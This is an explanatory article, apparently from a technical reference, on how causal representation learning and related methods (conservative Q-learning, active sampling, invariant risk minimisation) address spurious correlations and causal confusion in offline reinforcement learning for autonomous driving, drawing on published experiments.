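# Causal representation learning for robust offline reinforcement learning in driving

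## Learning to drive from recorded trips

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program only on a fixed set of recorded experience. In driving, the experience consists of logged trips, and the program is a *policy*, a rule that turns the current traffic situation into a steering and acceleration command. The policy is usually a neural network. Offline training suits driving because trip logs are plentiful, while ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which is dangerous on public roads.

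Driving logs record which things occurred together, but not which caused which. A policy trained on them can therefore learn to rely on features that merely accompany good driving in the recordings (a *spurious correlation*) and fail when that correlation no longer holds. Causal representation learning is meant to prevent this by training the policy's *representation*, its internal summary of the scene, to keep the features that affect what happens next and drop the rest.

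### The decision problem

The *ego vehicle* is the car being controlled, such as one turning left across oncoming traffic at a junction. The *state* is the description of the situation that the policy receives at one moment. *From Imitation to Optimization* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) uses a state made up of the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration and rate of turn; the position, velocity, size and type of the 15 nearest road users; points along nearby lanes and crosswalks; ten waypoints on the intended route; and eight numbers for the goal, the stop sign and the traffic light. The *action* in that paper is a pair of numbers for acceleration and the angle of the front wheels. The *reward* is a score for each moment, which in that paper rises with progress along the route and falls with harsh manoeuvres or when the car comes within 2.5 seconds of hitting a vehicle ahead.

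That reward combines progress and safety into a single score, which fixes the tradeoff between them. Results can be sensitive to this tradeoff. In *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL*, Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025) trained a camera-based policy with three penalties for crashing or leaving the road or route. In simulated emergencies, the policy collided in 46.2% of runs with a penalty of 5. The collision rate fell to 28.1% with a penalty of 10 but rose to 37.2% with a penalty of 20.

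The alternative is to keep danger in a separate account. A *cost* counts unsafe events such as collisions, leaving the road or speeding, and the designer sets a limit κ on it. Write J_R(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect to collect on a trip, and J_C(π) for the total cost it can expect to incur. The constrained decision problem is then

$$\text{choose } \pi \text{ to maximise } J_R(\pi), \text{ while keeping } J_C(\pi) \le \kappa .$$

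Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) use driving to motivate this form in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, because they think a single reward function for driving is hard to define. The limit κ applies to the average cost per trip, so if a collision has a cost of 1 and κ is 0.1, a policy that crashes on one trip in ten meets the limit. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which the total cost must be zero.

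How much the limit matters depends on the recordings. If the quickest left turns in the log also cut in front of oncoming cars, reward and safety conflict, and a method that maximizes only reward will probably break the limit. Liu and colleagues found that when the best-rewarded trips are already safe, ordinary offline methods can stay within the limit without any constraint.

### What a driving log holds

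A typical log contains the *ego status* (the car's own speed, acceleration and navigation command), camera images, and often lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Software turns the sensor data into a list of tracked road users or a bird's-eye view, a top-down grid of the surroundings. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists all of these as inputs to current systems, along with maps and route commands. The driver during the recording, human or machine, is called the *behaviour policy*.

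Recorded trips often lack some of the information reinforcement learning needs. Researchers usually compute rewards and costs afterwards from the recorded motion. Guillen-Perez had to reconstruct even the actions, by working out which acceleration and steering angle would have moved a simulated car from each recorded position to the next.

Crashes are scarce in recorded trips because competent drivers avoid them and staging them in traffic would be unethical. Most of a log is uneventful lane-following. A second paper by Guillen-Perez, *Mining the Long Tail* (2025), trained policies on more than 100,000 recorded scenes and varied only how often each sample came up in training. With uniform sampling, the policy collided in 16.0% of test scenes. Favouring samples on which five simpler policies disagreed about the right action cut this to 5.5%. So the recordings did contain useful information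 about danger, but it was sparse.

The scarcity of unsafe events is a bigger problem for the cost limit. If no recorded trip includes an unsafe event, every recorded cost is zero, and a model fitted to those costs can predict zero everywhere, even in the path of an oncoming lorry, in which case the constraint rules out nothing. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation* addresses this by adding a description of what counts as a violation. Noguchi and Yamamoto obtained their crashes by running noisy policies in a simulator reconstructed from real street recordings.

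### Copying the driver

The simplest way to learn from a log is *behaviour cloning*. The network receives a recorded state and outputs an action. Training reduces the difference between that action and the driver's, without using rewards.

A well-known weakness of cloning is that small mistakes can grow. A small mistake at the junction leaves the car at an angle that no recorded driver had. The policy has no example to follow there, so it is likely to make a larger mistake next. A mismatch between the training data and the situations met in use is called *distribution shift*.

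A test's design determines whether it reveals the weakness. In *open-loop testing*, the model receives a recorded scene, the tester compares its plan with the recording, and the next scene comes from the recording regardless of the plan. In *closed-loop testing*, the plan moves the car, usually in a simulator, and the next scene depends on where the car has gone. The other vehicles may replay their recorded paths or react to the car.

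A model that plans well from recorded frames can still drive badly on its own. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on junction turns. When each plan started from a recorded frame, the models produced successful plans for 86–95% of turns. When they drove on their own, they completed between 9% and 68%, depending on the model and the simulator, even under a more lenient rule. In a further experiment on three models, rotating the car by four degrees at the junction entry made each model fail roughly a fifth to a third of the turns it otherwise passed.

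### Improving on the driver

Offline reinforcement learning starts from the same log but uses the rewards. It estimates how well things turn out after each action in each state, and favours actions with good outcomes. In principle, the resulting policy can outperform the driver it learned from and recover from mistakes.

The evidence that offline reinforcement learning outperforms imitation in practice is mixed. Guillen-Perez trained a cloned policy and an offline reinforcement learning policy with the same network on the same recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo, then ran them in closed loop on 1,000 unseen scenes. The cloned policy succeeded in 17.3% of scenes and collided in 31.1%, while the offline reinforcement learning policy succeeded in 54.4% and collided in 4.1%. However, the cloned policy was a weak baseline that could lose its way on a straight road, and the offline reinforcement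 learning policy still failed in almost half the scenes. The margin was narrower in Noguchi and Yamamoto's simulated emergencies, where offline reinforcement learning led to collisions in 29.9% of runs, compared with 38.2% for the best imitation policy.

*Beyond Policy Support* (Selim, Cipriani and Johansson, 2026) began with a much stronger cloned planner and found little to gain. On difficult scenes with reacting traffic, plain offline reinforcement learning raised the average score from 68.2 to 70.1 out of 100. On randomly chosen scenes with replayed traffic, it lowered the score from 92.0 to 90.7. These studies used different tests, so they can be compared only loosely, but the benefit seems to depend a good deal on how well imitation had already worked. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives a compatible account, in which imitation supplies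 the starting policy and reinforcement learning refines it.

### Why untried actions look good

Most offline methods estimate a value Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. Training repeatedly moves each estimate towards a target, known as the Bellman update:

$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum causes trouble because it runs over all actions, including those that nobody took.

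Suppose the car has slowed down and reached the stop line while a vehicle is coming the other way. Every recorded driver waited, and waiting has a value of 5. Pulling out would cause a crash and has a true value of −20, but the log contains no example of it, and the network estimates its value as 8. The target for the earlier decision to slow down uses the higher estimate, so with r = 0 and γ = 0.95 it becomes 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 instead of the correct 4.75. Later updates carry the error back to earlier states. A car that learned by trial would pull out, crash, and correct the estimate, but a car trained offline never tries the action, so the error remains. This can happen even if the estimates are not too high on average, because taking the maximum favours actions whose values are overestimated.

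The standard remedy is pessimism about actions outside the data's *support*, meaning the region that the recordings cover well enough to judge. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced and Guillen-Perez used for driving, adds a penalty to the usual training error. In a common form it is

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\right),$$

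where the second average covers recorded actions only and α sets the strength. The first term behaves like a soft maximum. With values of 5 for waiting and 8 for pulling out it comes to about 8.05, so the bracket equals 3.05, and training can shrink it by pushing the 8 down. Once pulling out has dropped to 2, the bracket is about 0.05 and the pressure has almost gone. Waiting keeps a sensible value throughout because, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain, the ordinary Bellman error anchors the actions that do occur in the data. With a suitable α, the policy's expected value under the learned estimates stays below its true value. The guarantee does not extend to every single estimate.

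A cruder safeguard is to mix some cloning into the training. When Noguchi and Yamamoto removed the cloning term from their method, the collision rate in the emergency scenes rose from 29.9% to 87.3%.

Selim and colleagues point out that driving straight through a junction is well supported in any log, but not when another car is crossing. Their method therefore also penalises manoeuvres that fit badly with what the surrounding traffic did in the same recording. This extra penalty raised the reactive-traffic score from 70.1 to 72.9 on difficult scenes and from 83.0 to 86.3 on random ones. They also used the policy to drive a full-size truck on a snow-covered test track, but gave no scores for this demonstration.

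Both kinds of pessimism guard against unfamiliar behaviour, but not against familiar behaviour that the policy chose for the wrong reason. Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) remark in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that conservative methods do well on exactly the kind of narrow, biased data where such mistakes are most likely.

### Predicting actions from the reward and cost still to come

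Adding a cost limit to value-based training creates another difficulty. The usual approach raises the penalty on cost for as long as the estimated cost exceeds the limit, κ. If reward estimates are all too high by the same amount, the ranking of policies does not change. Liu and colleagues argue that a similar error in cost estimates does matter, because training compares them with a fixed number. For example, a policy with a true cost of 1.2 and an estimated cost of 0.9 would wrongly meet a limit of 1. The designer must also choose κ before training and retrain to change it.

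Their constrained decision transformer uses neither a maximum over untried actions nor a fixed limit. It treats a trip as a sequence, as a language model treats text, and learns to predict the driver's next action from the most recent states and actions and two running totals. *Reward-to-go* is the total reward over the rest of the recorded trip, and *cost-to-go* is the total cost over the same period. Training is thus a form of cloning in which each example is labelled with the trip's outcome.

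In use the future is unknown, so the operator supplies the totals. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual choice: the highest reward found in the data, and the cost limit itself. After each step the program subtracts what has just occurred,

$$R_{t+1}=R_t-r_t, \qquad C_{t+1}=C_t-c_t ,$$

a scheme that *CORMA* (2026) still gives as standard. A car that starts with a cost budget of 2 and incurs 1 for speeding on the approach has 1 left for the junction. Changing the limit means changing a number at the start of the trip. FUSION, a driving method with a section of its own below, extends this design.

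Under this scheme, the model still has to extrapolate if no recorded trip combined the highest reward with such a low cost. Liu and colleagues found that simply adding a cost target to the input hardly ensures safety, and they had to modify the training as well. A low cost-to-go label also does not distinguish trips through the junction that had zero cost because the driver was careful from those where the driver was lucky that nobody was coming.

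### Observing and intervening

Separating carefulness from luck requires a way to write down causes. A *structural causal model* is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and independent noise. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers a general form that suits driving, in which the action depends on the state S and another factor U, while the reward and the next state depend on S, U and the action. If the log does not record U, U is a hidden *confounder*, a common cause that makes the action and its outcome correlate.

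To *observe* an action is to look up the cases in which drivers took it. To *intervene*, written do(A = a), is to set the action from outside, which deletes the equation that normally determines it and leaves the others alone. For the expected reward the difference comes down to one term:

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,a]=\sum_u \mathbb{E}[R\mid s,a,u]\,P(u\mid s,a), \qquad \mathbb{E}[R\mid s,do(a)]=\sum_u \mathbb{E}[R\mid s,a,u]\,P(u\mid s).$$

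In a hypothetical example, a cyclist is visible to the driver but missing from the log on 20% of approaches to a junction. Drivers brake 90% of the time when the cyclist is there and 10% of the time otherwise. Near misses happen only when the cyclist is there, 20% of the time if the car brakes and 60% of the time if it drives on.

| Action | Near misses in the recordings | Near misses if the action is set from outside |
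|---|---|---|
| Brake | 13.8% | 4.0% |
| Drive on | 1.6% | 12.0% |

Braking cuts the danger to a third, but in the log it looks more than eight times as dangerous as driving on. A policy that takes over the car chooses actions by its own rule, without the driver's view of the cyclist, so the right-hand column describes what will happen to it. The log supplies only the left-hand column. When a policy relies on a link like the one there between braking and danger, instead of on the true cause, researchers call it *causal confusion*.

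## How recorded driving teaches false correlations

A policy can learn false correlations even from logs that record everything relevant, not only from logs that omit something, such as a cyclist. These correlations come from side effects of the driver's actions, the smoothness of ordinary driving, the driver's habits, and road conditions that tend to occur together. The remedies differ, and recording more about each scene can make some of these problems worse.

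### Side effects of the driver's actions

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example, a thought experiment in which two policies with the same network architecture are trained to imitate a driver. One policy sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the car brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Braking lasts for many frames, and the light is already on in all but the first of them, so the policy that sees the dashboard can predict the driver's braking almost perfectly from the light. This rule is useless when the policy drives the car, because the light comes on only after the car has braked. The policy with the masked dashboard has less information, but it drives better because it has to base its braking on what is on the road, such as a pedestrian.

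Besides the brake light thought experiment, the paper tests the idea on five simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, controlling a one-legged hopping robot, and playing three Atari games. In one version of each task, the policy also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a small symbol on the screen. Policies with and without this information predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations held back from training. When they had to act, the policies with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to match the scores of those without it, or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions more accurately but played worse.

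Statistics alone may not expose the side effect. A standard test asks whether a feature still carries information about the action after accounting for the previous state and action. In the hill-climbing task, the expert's action shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with its two real causes, and 0.654 bits with the copy of the previous action. After accounting for the past, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits, so by this test nothing in the state caused the action. The car's position and speed follow exactly from its position, speed and action a moment earlier, so they add no new information. Much of a traffic scene is nearly as predictable from one frame to the next.

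For this reason, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of the input features, ran it with different subsets switched on, and used the total reward to infer which features to keep. On the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, this method found the true causes within tens of trial runs. It worked less well when each input number mixed several features, as raw pixels do. An offline method cannot make such trial runs.

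### Copying the previous action

A single camera frame does not show how fast other vehicles are moving, so designers often give the policy several recent frames. Those frames also show what the car itself has just been doing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light that turns green. The driver brakes for a long time, then accelerates for a long time. A policy that repeats the previous action is right at every moment except the one when the light changes. It would score 99.5% on a 200-frame clip, but it would never pull away on the road because it would keep repeating its own braking.

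Wen and colleagues call this the *copycat problem*. They expect it wherever the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can work out the previous action from its input. To test this, they cloned experts on six simulated robot tasks, giving each policy two successive observations, then trained a separate network to predict the next action from the previous nine. The clones' actions were easier to predict than the experts' on all six tasks. For a humanoid robot, the prediction error was 0.693 for the expert and 0.018 for the clone. Cloning earned the smallest share of the expert's reward on the tasks where the clones were most repetitive relative to their experts. Some clones trained to make a robot run never started to move.

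There is similar evidence from driving. De Haan and colleagues reprint results by Wang and others, who trained policies with and without the car's past positions as an input, using the realistic street scenes of the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*.

| Measure | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-back recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
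| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but one policy did better on every driving measure while the other had the lower prediction error. A developer who chose between them by their fit to recorded driving would pick the one that drives worse.

The car's current speed can cause the same problem even when a policy sees no past frames. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) used behavior cloning to train policies on up to 100 hours of driving by a program in the CARLA simulator. Each policy received one image, the car's speed and a route command. A stationary car in the recordings nearly always stays stationary in the next moment, so the policies linked zero speed with not accelerating. They stopped too often and then struggled to restart, which the paper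 calls the *inertia problem*. Speed is part of the ego status, which gives planners a similar shortcut in benchmarks that score a plan against a recording.

The inertia problem got worse with more data, as a larger share of trips failed because the car stood still. Of the policies trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours, those trained on 10 hours did best in most conditions. Codevilla and colleagues tried to weaken the link by making the image-processing part of the network also predict the car's speed, so that it would pick up visual cues such as free space and traffic lights. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and some cars still got stuck.

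### The driver's habits

A correlation can also come from the behaviour policy's driving habits. Suppose every driver in a fleet moves into the left lane well before a left turn and keeps out of it otherwise. After the lane change, the car's lane predicts the turn as well as the navigation command does, so a learned policy can ignore the command and still do as well on the recorded trips. If roadworks then force the car out of the left lane before a left turn, such a policy will miss the turn.

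Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this *policy confounding*. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the policy's representation keeps. A behaviour policy π confounds the representation if, for some state and action,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a)\neq R^{\pi}(do(\Phi(s)),a),$$

or if the same mismatch holds for the next state. The left side is the average reward for action a when the car has reached Φ(s) by following π. The right side covers every state that shares Φ(s), including those that π never visits. If Φ keeps only the lane, turning left from the left lane always pays on the recorded trips. It does not always pay if something other than the driver's habit put the car there.

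The main experiment uses a small maze. A coloured signal at the start indicates which of two goals is correct, and the agent must remember it. A trained agent takes the upper path for one colour and the lower path for the other, so it can soon forget the signal and infer the colour from its position. The test adds a patch of ice that slides the agent from one path to the other. PPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains only on fresh experience from the current policy, at first improved on the icy maze, then got worse as the agent settled into its usual routes. DQN, which also reuses stored experience from earlier policies, stayed optimal in both mazes when it stored the last 100,000 steps. With only 10,000 stored steps, its score on the icy maze fell too.

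A driving log resembles DQN's replay buffer, except that the agent can't add new experience to it. By the same reasoning, a log from many drivers with different habits should contain less policy confounding than an equally long log from one rule-based driver. Suau and colleagues tested only small grid worlds and did not establish how strong the effect is in realistic settings.

A later paper gives part of the mechanism. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, studies the *advantage*, which is the value of an action minus the average value of the situation. If the average comes from a representation Φ, the advantage equals

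$$A^{\pi}_{\Phi}(s,a)=\big(1-P^{\pi}(s,a\mid\Phi(s))\big)\,\big(Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\tilde Q\big),$$

where Q̃ is the average value of all the other state-action pairs that Φ cannot tell apart from this one. The first factor shrinks as a pair becomes more common, so routine experience counts for less in training and rare experience for more.

In one example, an agent collects a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. The agent nearly always has the key when it is near the door, so it may learn to ignore whether it has it. Moving to the door with the key has a value of 1 under every policy. The advantage of that move falls from 0.305, when the agent moves at random and has the key on 83% of its visits to that spot, to 0.006, when it has the key on 99.9% of them. Moving to the door without the key becomes rarer over the same range, and its advantage grows in magnitude from −0.695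 to −0.994. PPO agents trained on plain values failed when they started near the door without the key, while agents trained on advantages succeeded. Many PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch, which cancels the effect and probably explains why PPO did badly in the 2023 paper.

This probably does not carry over to offline driving. The formula assumes that the values come at least partly from returns measured in the full state, but conservative Q-learning and similar methods learn their values entirely with a network, which can lose the same features as the policy. The experiments were also run in grid worlds, and Suau draws no conclusion about more complex tasks.

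### Conditions that occur together

Some features are correlated because of where and when people recorded the trips. Gupta and colleagues mention driving systems that stop at every pedestrian crossing, occupied or not, because crossings and pedestrians often appear together in the data. Road type and traffic can be linked in the same way. If a log contains dense traffic only on city streets and light traffic only on motorways, a policy can learn to set its speed by road type and give little weight to the surrounding cars. It would then perform badly in dense motorway traffic.

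A false correlation can involve features that no driver would think relevant. Codevilla and colleagues noticed that their policies reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour were more common in the training data. A car's colour has no bearing on whether to brake for it, but the policies had apparently learned what an obstacle looks like partly from the typical cars in the simulator.

In principle, this is the easiest kind of false correlation to remove, because new recordings can separate the two features. A few hours of driving on congested motorways would help more than another thousand hours of the usual mixture. But it is hard to know in advance which combinations are missing.

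### Causes missing from the log

Drivers also react to things that nobody recorded. A driver who hears a siren pulls over, but a log made with cameras alone does not include the sound. A policy trained on that log will learn to associate the manoeuvre with whatever the cameras did record, such as nearby cars slowing down, and may then pull over in ordinary congestion.

In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) writes that most offline reinforcement learning research deals with distribution shift and pays less attention to such hidden confounders. In the survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) identify offline learning and incomplete observation as the settings where spurious correlations are most likely to mislead an agent. Recording more trips of the same kind does not help here because, as with the cyclist,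 it only makes the estimates of the misleading averages more precise.

### Does learning from rewards help?

Most of the evidence so far concerns behavior cloning or agents that learn by trial and error. Offline reinforcement learning also has recorded rewards, which could in principle show that a feature is useless. Gupta and colleagues tested this with conservative Q-learning in three environments.

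Traffic-World, the closest of the three to driving, is a small grid in which the agent queues behind other vehicles, passes a traffic light and reaches a goal. In most of the dataset's 7,000 episodes, the light stays green throughout. In some, the agent waits at a red light behind another vehicle, and in only a couple, the agent is at the front of the queue when the light turns red. The researchers added a tile in the corner of the image that flashes yellow whenever the vehicle ahead is stopped, like a brake light. Obeying the tile gives the right action for 98% of the data points.

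Ordinary test episodes would barely show whether an agent responds to the tile or the traffic light, so the paper averages the reward over four scenarios.

| Scenario | What an agent that obeys only the tile would do |
|---|---|
| Clear road, green light, tile flashing | Stop for no reason |
| Clear road, red light, tile not flashing | Run the red light |
| Queue ahead, light turns red as the agent reaches it | Follow the traffic through the red light |
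| Queue ahead, light always green | Drive correctly |

With the tile in the images, the agent took four times as many gradient steps (updates of the network) to match the performance of an agent trained without it. The false correlation delayed the right solution because the network first learned the rule that fits 98% of the data and learned the exceptions only when little other error remained.

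A delay can still cause lasting errors if developers stop training too early. In the second environment, a maze game, 6,000 episodes had the goal in the top-right corner and 200 had it in a random place (the paper's appendix swaps these two numbers). Agents soon learned to reach the corner even in hard mazes, but they kept going there when the goal was elsewhere. Their score on typical mazes levelled off after 10,000 to 20,000 steps, so anyone who tested only on those mazes would have stopped training then, while the agents were still mistaking the corner for the goal.

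The paper's remedy is *active sampling*, which changes how often training uses each example but not the dataset or the training objective. The researchers trained several Q-networks side by side, measured the disagreement between their estimates of an action's advantage, and sampled examples with more disagreement more often. A variant used the size of the Bellman error instead. In Traffic-World, frames in which the tile flashed but the recorded agent correctly moved forward ranked in the top 2% for disagreement after one pass through the data, although nobody had labeled the tile as misleading.

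Active sampling nearly eliminated the delay in Traffic-World, although results for the variant based on Bellman error varied widely between training runs. In the maze, it matched the best score of uniform sampling in half the steps, and the final scores were similar. The largest gain came in the third environment, the Atari racing game Enduro with the previous action displayed on the screen, where the final score was about 40% higher than with uniform sampling. Active sampling with 70% of the data also beat uniform sampling with all of it, so the mixture of examples mattered more than their number.

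The same effect may partly explain why Guillen-Perez's driving policies collided far less when training favoured the scenes on which simpler policies disagreed. But a lower collision rate does not show that a policy has stopped relying on a false correlation, since rare scenes also contain manoeuvres that the policy would otherwise never learn.

Active sampling can only repeat exceptions that the log contains, so no sampling scheme could have helped if the tile had been right for every data point. It also needs a good measure of disagreement, and in Enduro an ensemble of ten networks picked more useful examples than an ensemble of three. Random noise in the rewards could also skew the sampling, because noisy examples keep a high error however well the network has learned.

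Gupta and colleagues trained agents on 20 Atari games with and without the previous action on the screen, and the confusion appeared in only a few games, including Enduro. De Haan and colleagues had found it in all three Atari games they tried, but they trained their agents by cloning. The results are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a policy does not always learn a shortcut present in its input, and that training with rewards may offer some protection.

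### Why pessimism does not cure it

The agents in these experiments were already pessimistic about actions that are rare in the data, but this pessimism did not prevent the confusion. Whether an action counts as rare depends on which situations the network treats as the same.

Suppose that a network looks only at the brake lights of the vehicle ahead and treats every moment without brake lights as one situation. In 98% of those moments the road was clear and the driver drove on. In the other 2% the driver was first in line at a red light and waited. For this merged situation, the penalty from the previous section is proportional to

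$$\log\sum_a e^{Q(a)}-\sum_a \beta(a)\,Q(a),$$

where β(a) is the share of recordings with action a. Its slope with respect to Q(a) is the difference between the softmax share of that action, e^{Q(a)} divided by the sum over all actions, and β(a). The pressure disappears when the two shares are equal, which happens when

$$Q(\text{drive on})-Q(\text{wait})=\ln\frac{0.98}{0.02}\approx 3.9 .$$

The penalty therefore favours driving on by a wide margin, even at the red light, because the network cannot detect that the situation is different. The Bellman error does not correct this, because no recorded driver ran the red light and so the log contains no bad outcome that would lower the high value.

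The network could lower the penalty further by learning to tell red from green, but only slightly. It can get the penalty down to about 0.10 while ignoring the traffic light, and perfect use of the light can bring it close to zero. If red lights made up half of these moments instead of 2%, the reduction would be about 0.69, or seven times as large. Active sampling works by increasing the share of red lights, whereas greater pessimism only puts more weight on the penalty and leaves that share unchanged.

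### Is it only covariate shift?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that most of what people call causal confusion is due to *covariate shift* rather than a causal problem. Covariate shift is a form of distribution shift in which the inputs change but the right response to each input stays the same. In driving, feedback makes the shift worse. If a policy that relies on its previous action brakes once by mistake, it receives "braking" as an input at the next moment and brakes again.

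Their argument depends on the definition of a confounder. De Haan and colleagues named the previous state and action as the confounder behind the brake-light effect, but the learner in their experiments could observe both. With both observed, the expert's response to a state was the same whether the state arose naturally or somebody set it, so P(a | do(s)) = P(a | s). Given unlimited data that cover every situation and a flexible enough network, cloning would recover the expert's rule even with the brake light in the input. On this view, the failures come from too little data or too limited a network.

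Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes. If a cloned policy has error rate ε on the states the driver visited, and a trip has T decisions, the number of extra bad decisions can grow as T²ε in the worst case. With 100 decisions and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 100, so every decision could be wrong. If errors did not compound, the number would grow as Tε, which is one bad decision in this example.

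- **Easy:** the network can represent the driver's rule exactly. More data push ε towards zero, and plain cloning is enough.
- **Goldilocks:** the network cannot represent the rule exactly, but the driver at least occasionally visited every state that the policy will reach. If the policy visits no state more than C times as often as the driver did, the bound for cloning is TCε. Running the policy in a simulator shows where it goes, and giving more weight to recordings from those states can bring the bound down to about Tε.
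- **Hard:** the network cannot represent the rule, and the driver never visited some of the states. The only general remedy is to ask the driver what to do in them.

Spencer and colleagues support this with cloning results on seven standard control tasks, using 25 expert demonstrations for each. Plain cloning came close to the expert on most of them, scoring 3,258 on the hopping robot task, for example, against the expert's 3,554. With better optimisation and different networks, they also got reasonable results when they repeated experiments in which earlier papers, including the one by de Haan and colleagues, had reported poor cloning. That weakens the original evidence for causal confusion but does not settle the question for driving, since Spencer and colleagues themselves consider these tasks too easy to show the compounding errors of real vehicles.

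The two accounts differ mainly in what they predict about more data.

| Account | More recordings of the same kind | Letting the policy drive during training |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Cures the problem if the network is flexible enough and the recordings cover all situations | Helps, because training then includes the states that the policy reaches |
| Causal confusion | Helps little as long as the false correlation holds in the new recordings | Helps, because the policy's own mistakes break the correlation |

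The evidence on data is mixed. In Traffic-World the confusion faded with longer training on the same recordings, which fits the view of Spencer and colleagues that the policy could have learned the correct rule. In CARLA the inertia problem grew with more data. This seems to support the causal account, although Spencer and colleagues would not expect data alone to cure the problem there, because the cloned policy could not have represented exactly the rule used by the program that drove. The program had the exact position of every car and pedestrian, while the policy had only one image and a speed reading. Spencer and colleagues would still have to explain why the problem got worse. Codevilla and colleagues attribute this to the extra hours being mostly routine driving, which strengthens the link between standing still and staying still faster than it adds exceptions.

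Both accounts predict that closed-loop training helps, and often it does. De Haan and colleagues found that GAIL, an imitation method that lets the policy act during training, learned the hopping task equally well with and without the previous action in its input, although it needed about 1,500 episodes. But the PPO agents in *Bad Habits* trained in closed loop throughout and still forgot the signal once their routes had become regular. Replacing 20% of their actions with random ones prevented this in the icy maze but not in the key-and-door task. Closed-loop training seems to remove a false correlation only while the practice stays varied enough to break it.

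For a policy trained only on a log, the dispute matters less in practice than it seems, because offline training allows neither questions to the driver nor practice runs. On either account, the outcome depends on whether the log contains enough moments when the brake light or the hazard appears without the other, or when the lane doesn't match the route.

The terms a paper uses also depend partly on how it models the problem. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard that made the driver brake as a hidden confounder that causes both the braking and the brake light, even though the original experiments had no unrecorded variable. When the log does omit a cause, Spencer and colleagues accept the causal diagnosis and agree that cloning performs poorly even with unlimited data. For example, a policy trained on silent video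 will not learn to respond to sirens, however many hours of video there are.

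## What makes a representation causal or invariant

Even a log that sometimes breaks a false correlation helps only if the training method can work out which features to keep. Papers call those features "causal" or "invariant", often interchangeably. The words cover four different properties, and a feature can have one without having the others. It may have a stable relation to the outcome, directly cause the outcome, separate states that lead to different futures, or match a true variable behind the sensor data.

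### Relations that hold in every environment

*Invariant prediction* uses recordings sorted into *environments*, which are batches made under different conditions, such as in different cities. A set of features is invariant if the best way to predict the outcome from them is the same in every environment.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate this with three variables. In driving terms, X₁ could be the urgency of the hazard ahead, Y how hard the driver brakes, and X₂ the reading of a brake gauge on the dashboard:

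$$X_1=N_1,\qquad Y=X_1+N_2,\qquad X_2=Y+N_3 .$$

The N terms are independent noise. N₁ and N₂ have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while N₃ always has a variance of 1. A least-squares fit on both inputs gives the gauge a weight of 0.91 in one environment and 0.95 in the other. A fit on the hazard alone gives the hazard a weight of exactly 1 in both. The hazard-only fit is invariant and, unlike the two-input fit, still works if somebody disconnects the gauge.

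Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, explain that if a set of variables contains all the direct causes of an outcome, and the environments do not change how the outcome responds to them, the relation between the set and the outcome is the same in every environment. Their method therefore looks for causes by testing every subset of the variables for a stable relation and keeping only the variables that appear in all the subsets that pass. If each test has a 5% error rate, the chance of including any variable that is not a cause is at most 5%. With a single environment, even the empty subset passes, so the method returns no causes.

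The number of subsets doubles with each variable. Twenty variables give about a million subsets, and a camera image has far more than 20 pixels. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, replaces the search with training. An encoder Φ turns the input into features, and a final layer w turns the features into a prediction. If R^e is the prediction error in environment e, the objective is

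$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e .$$

The constraint means that retraining the final layer on any one environment would not improve it there. This is hard to solve exactly, so the practical version fixes w at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_e R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 .$$

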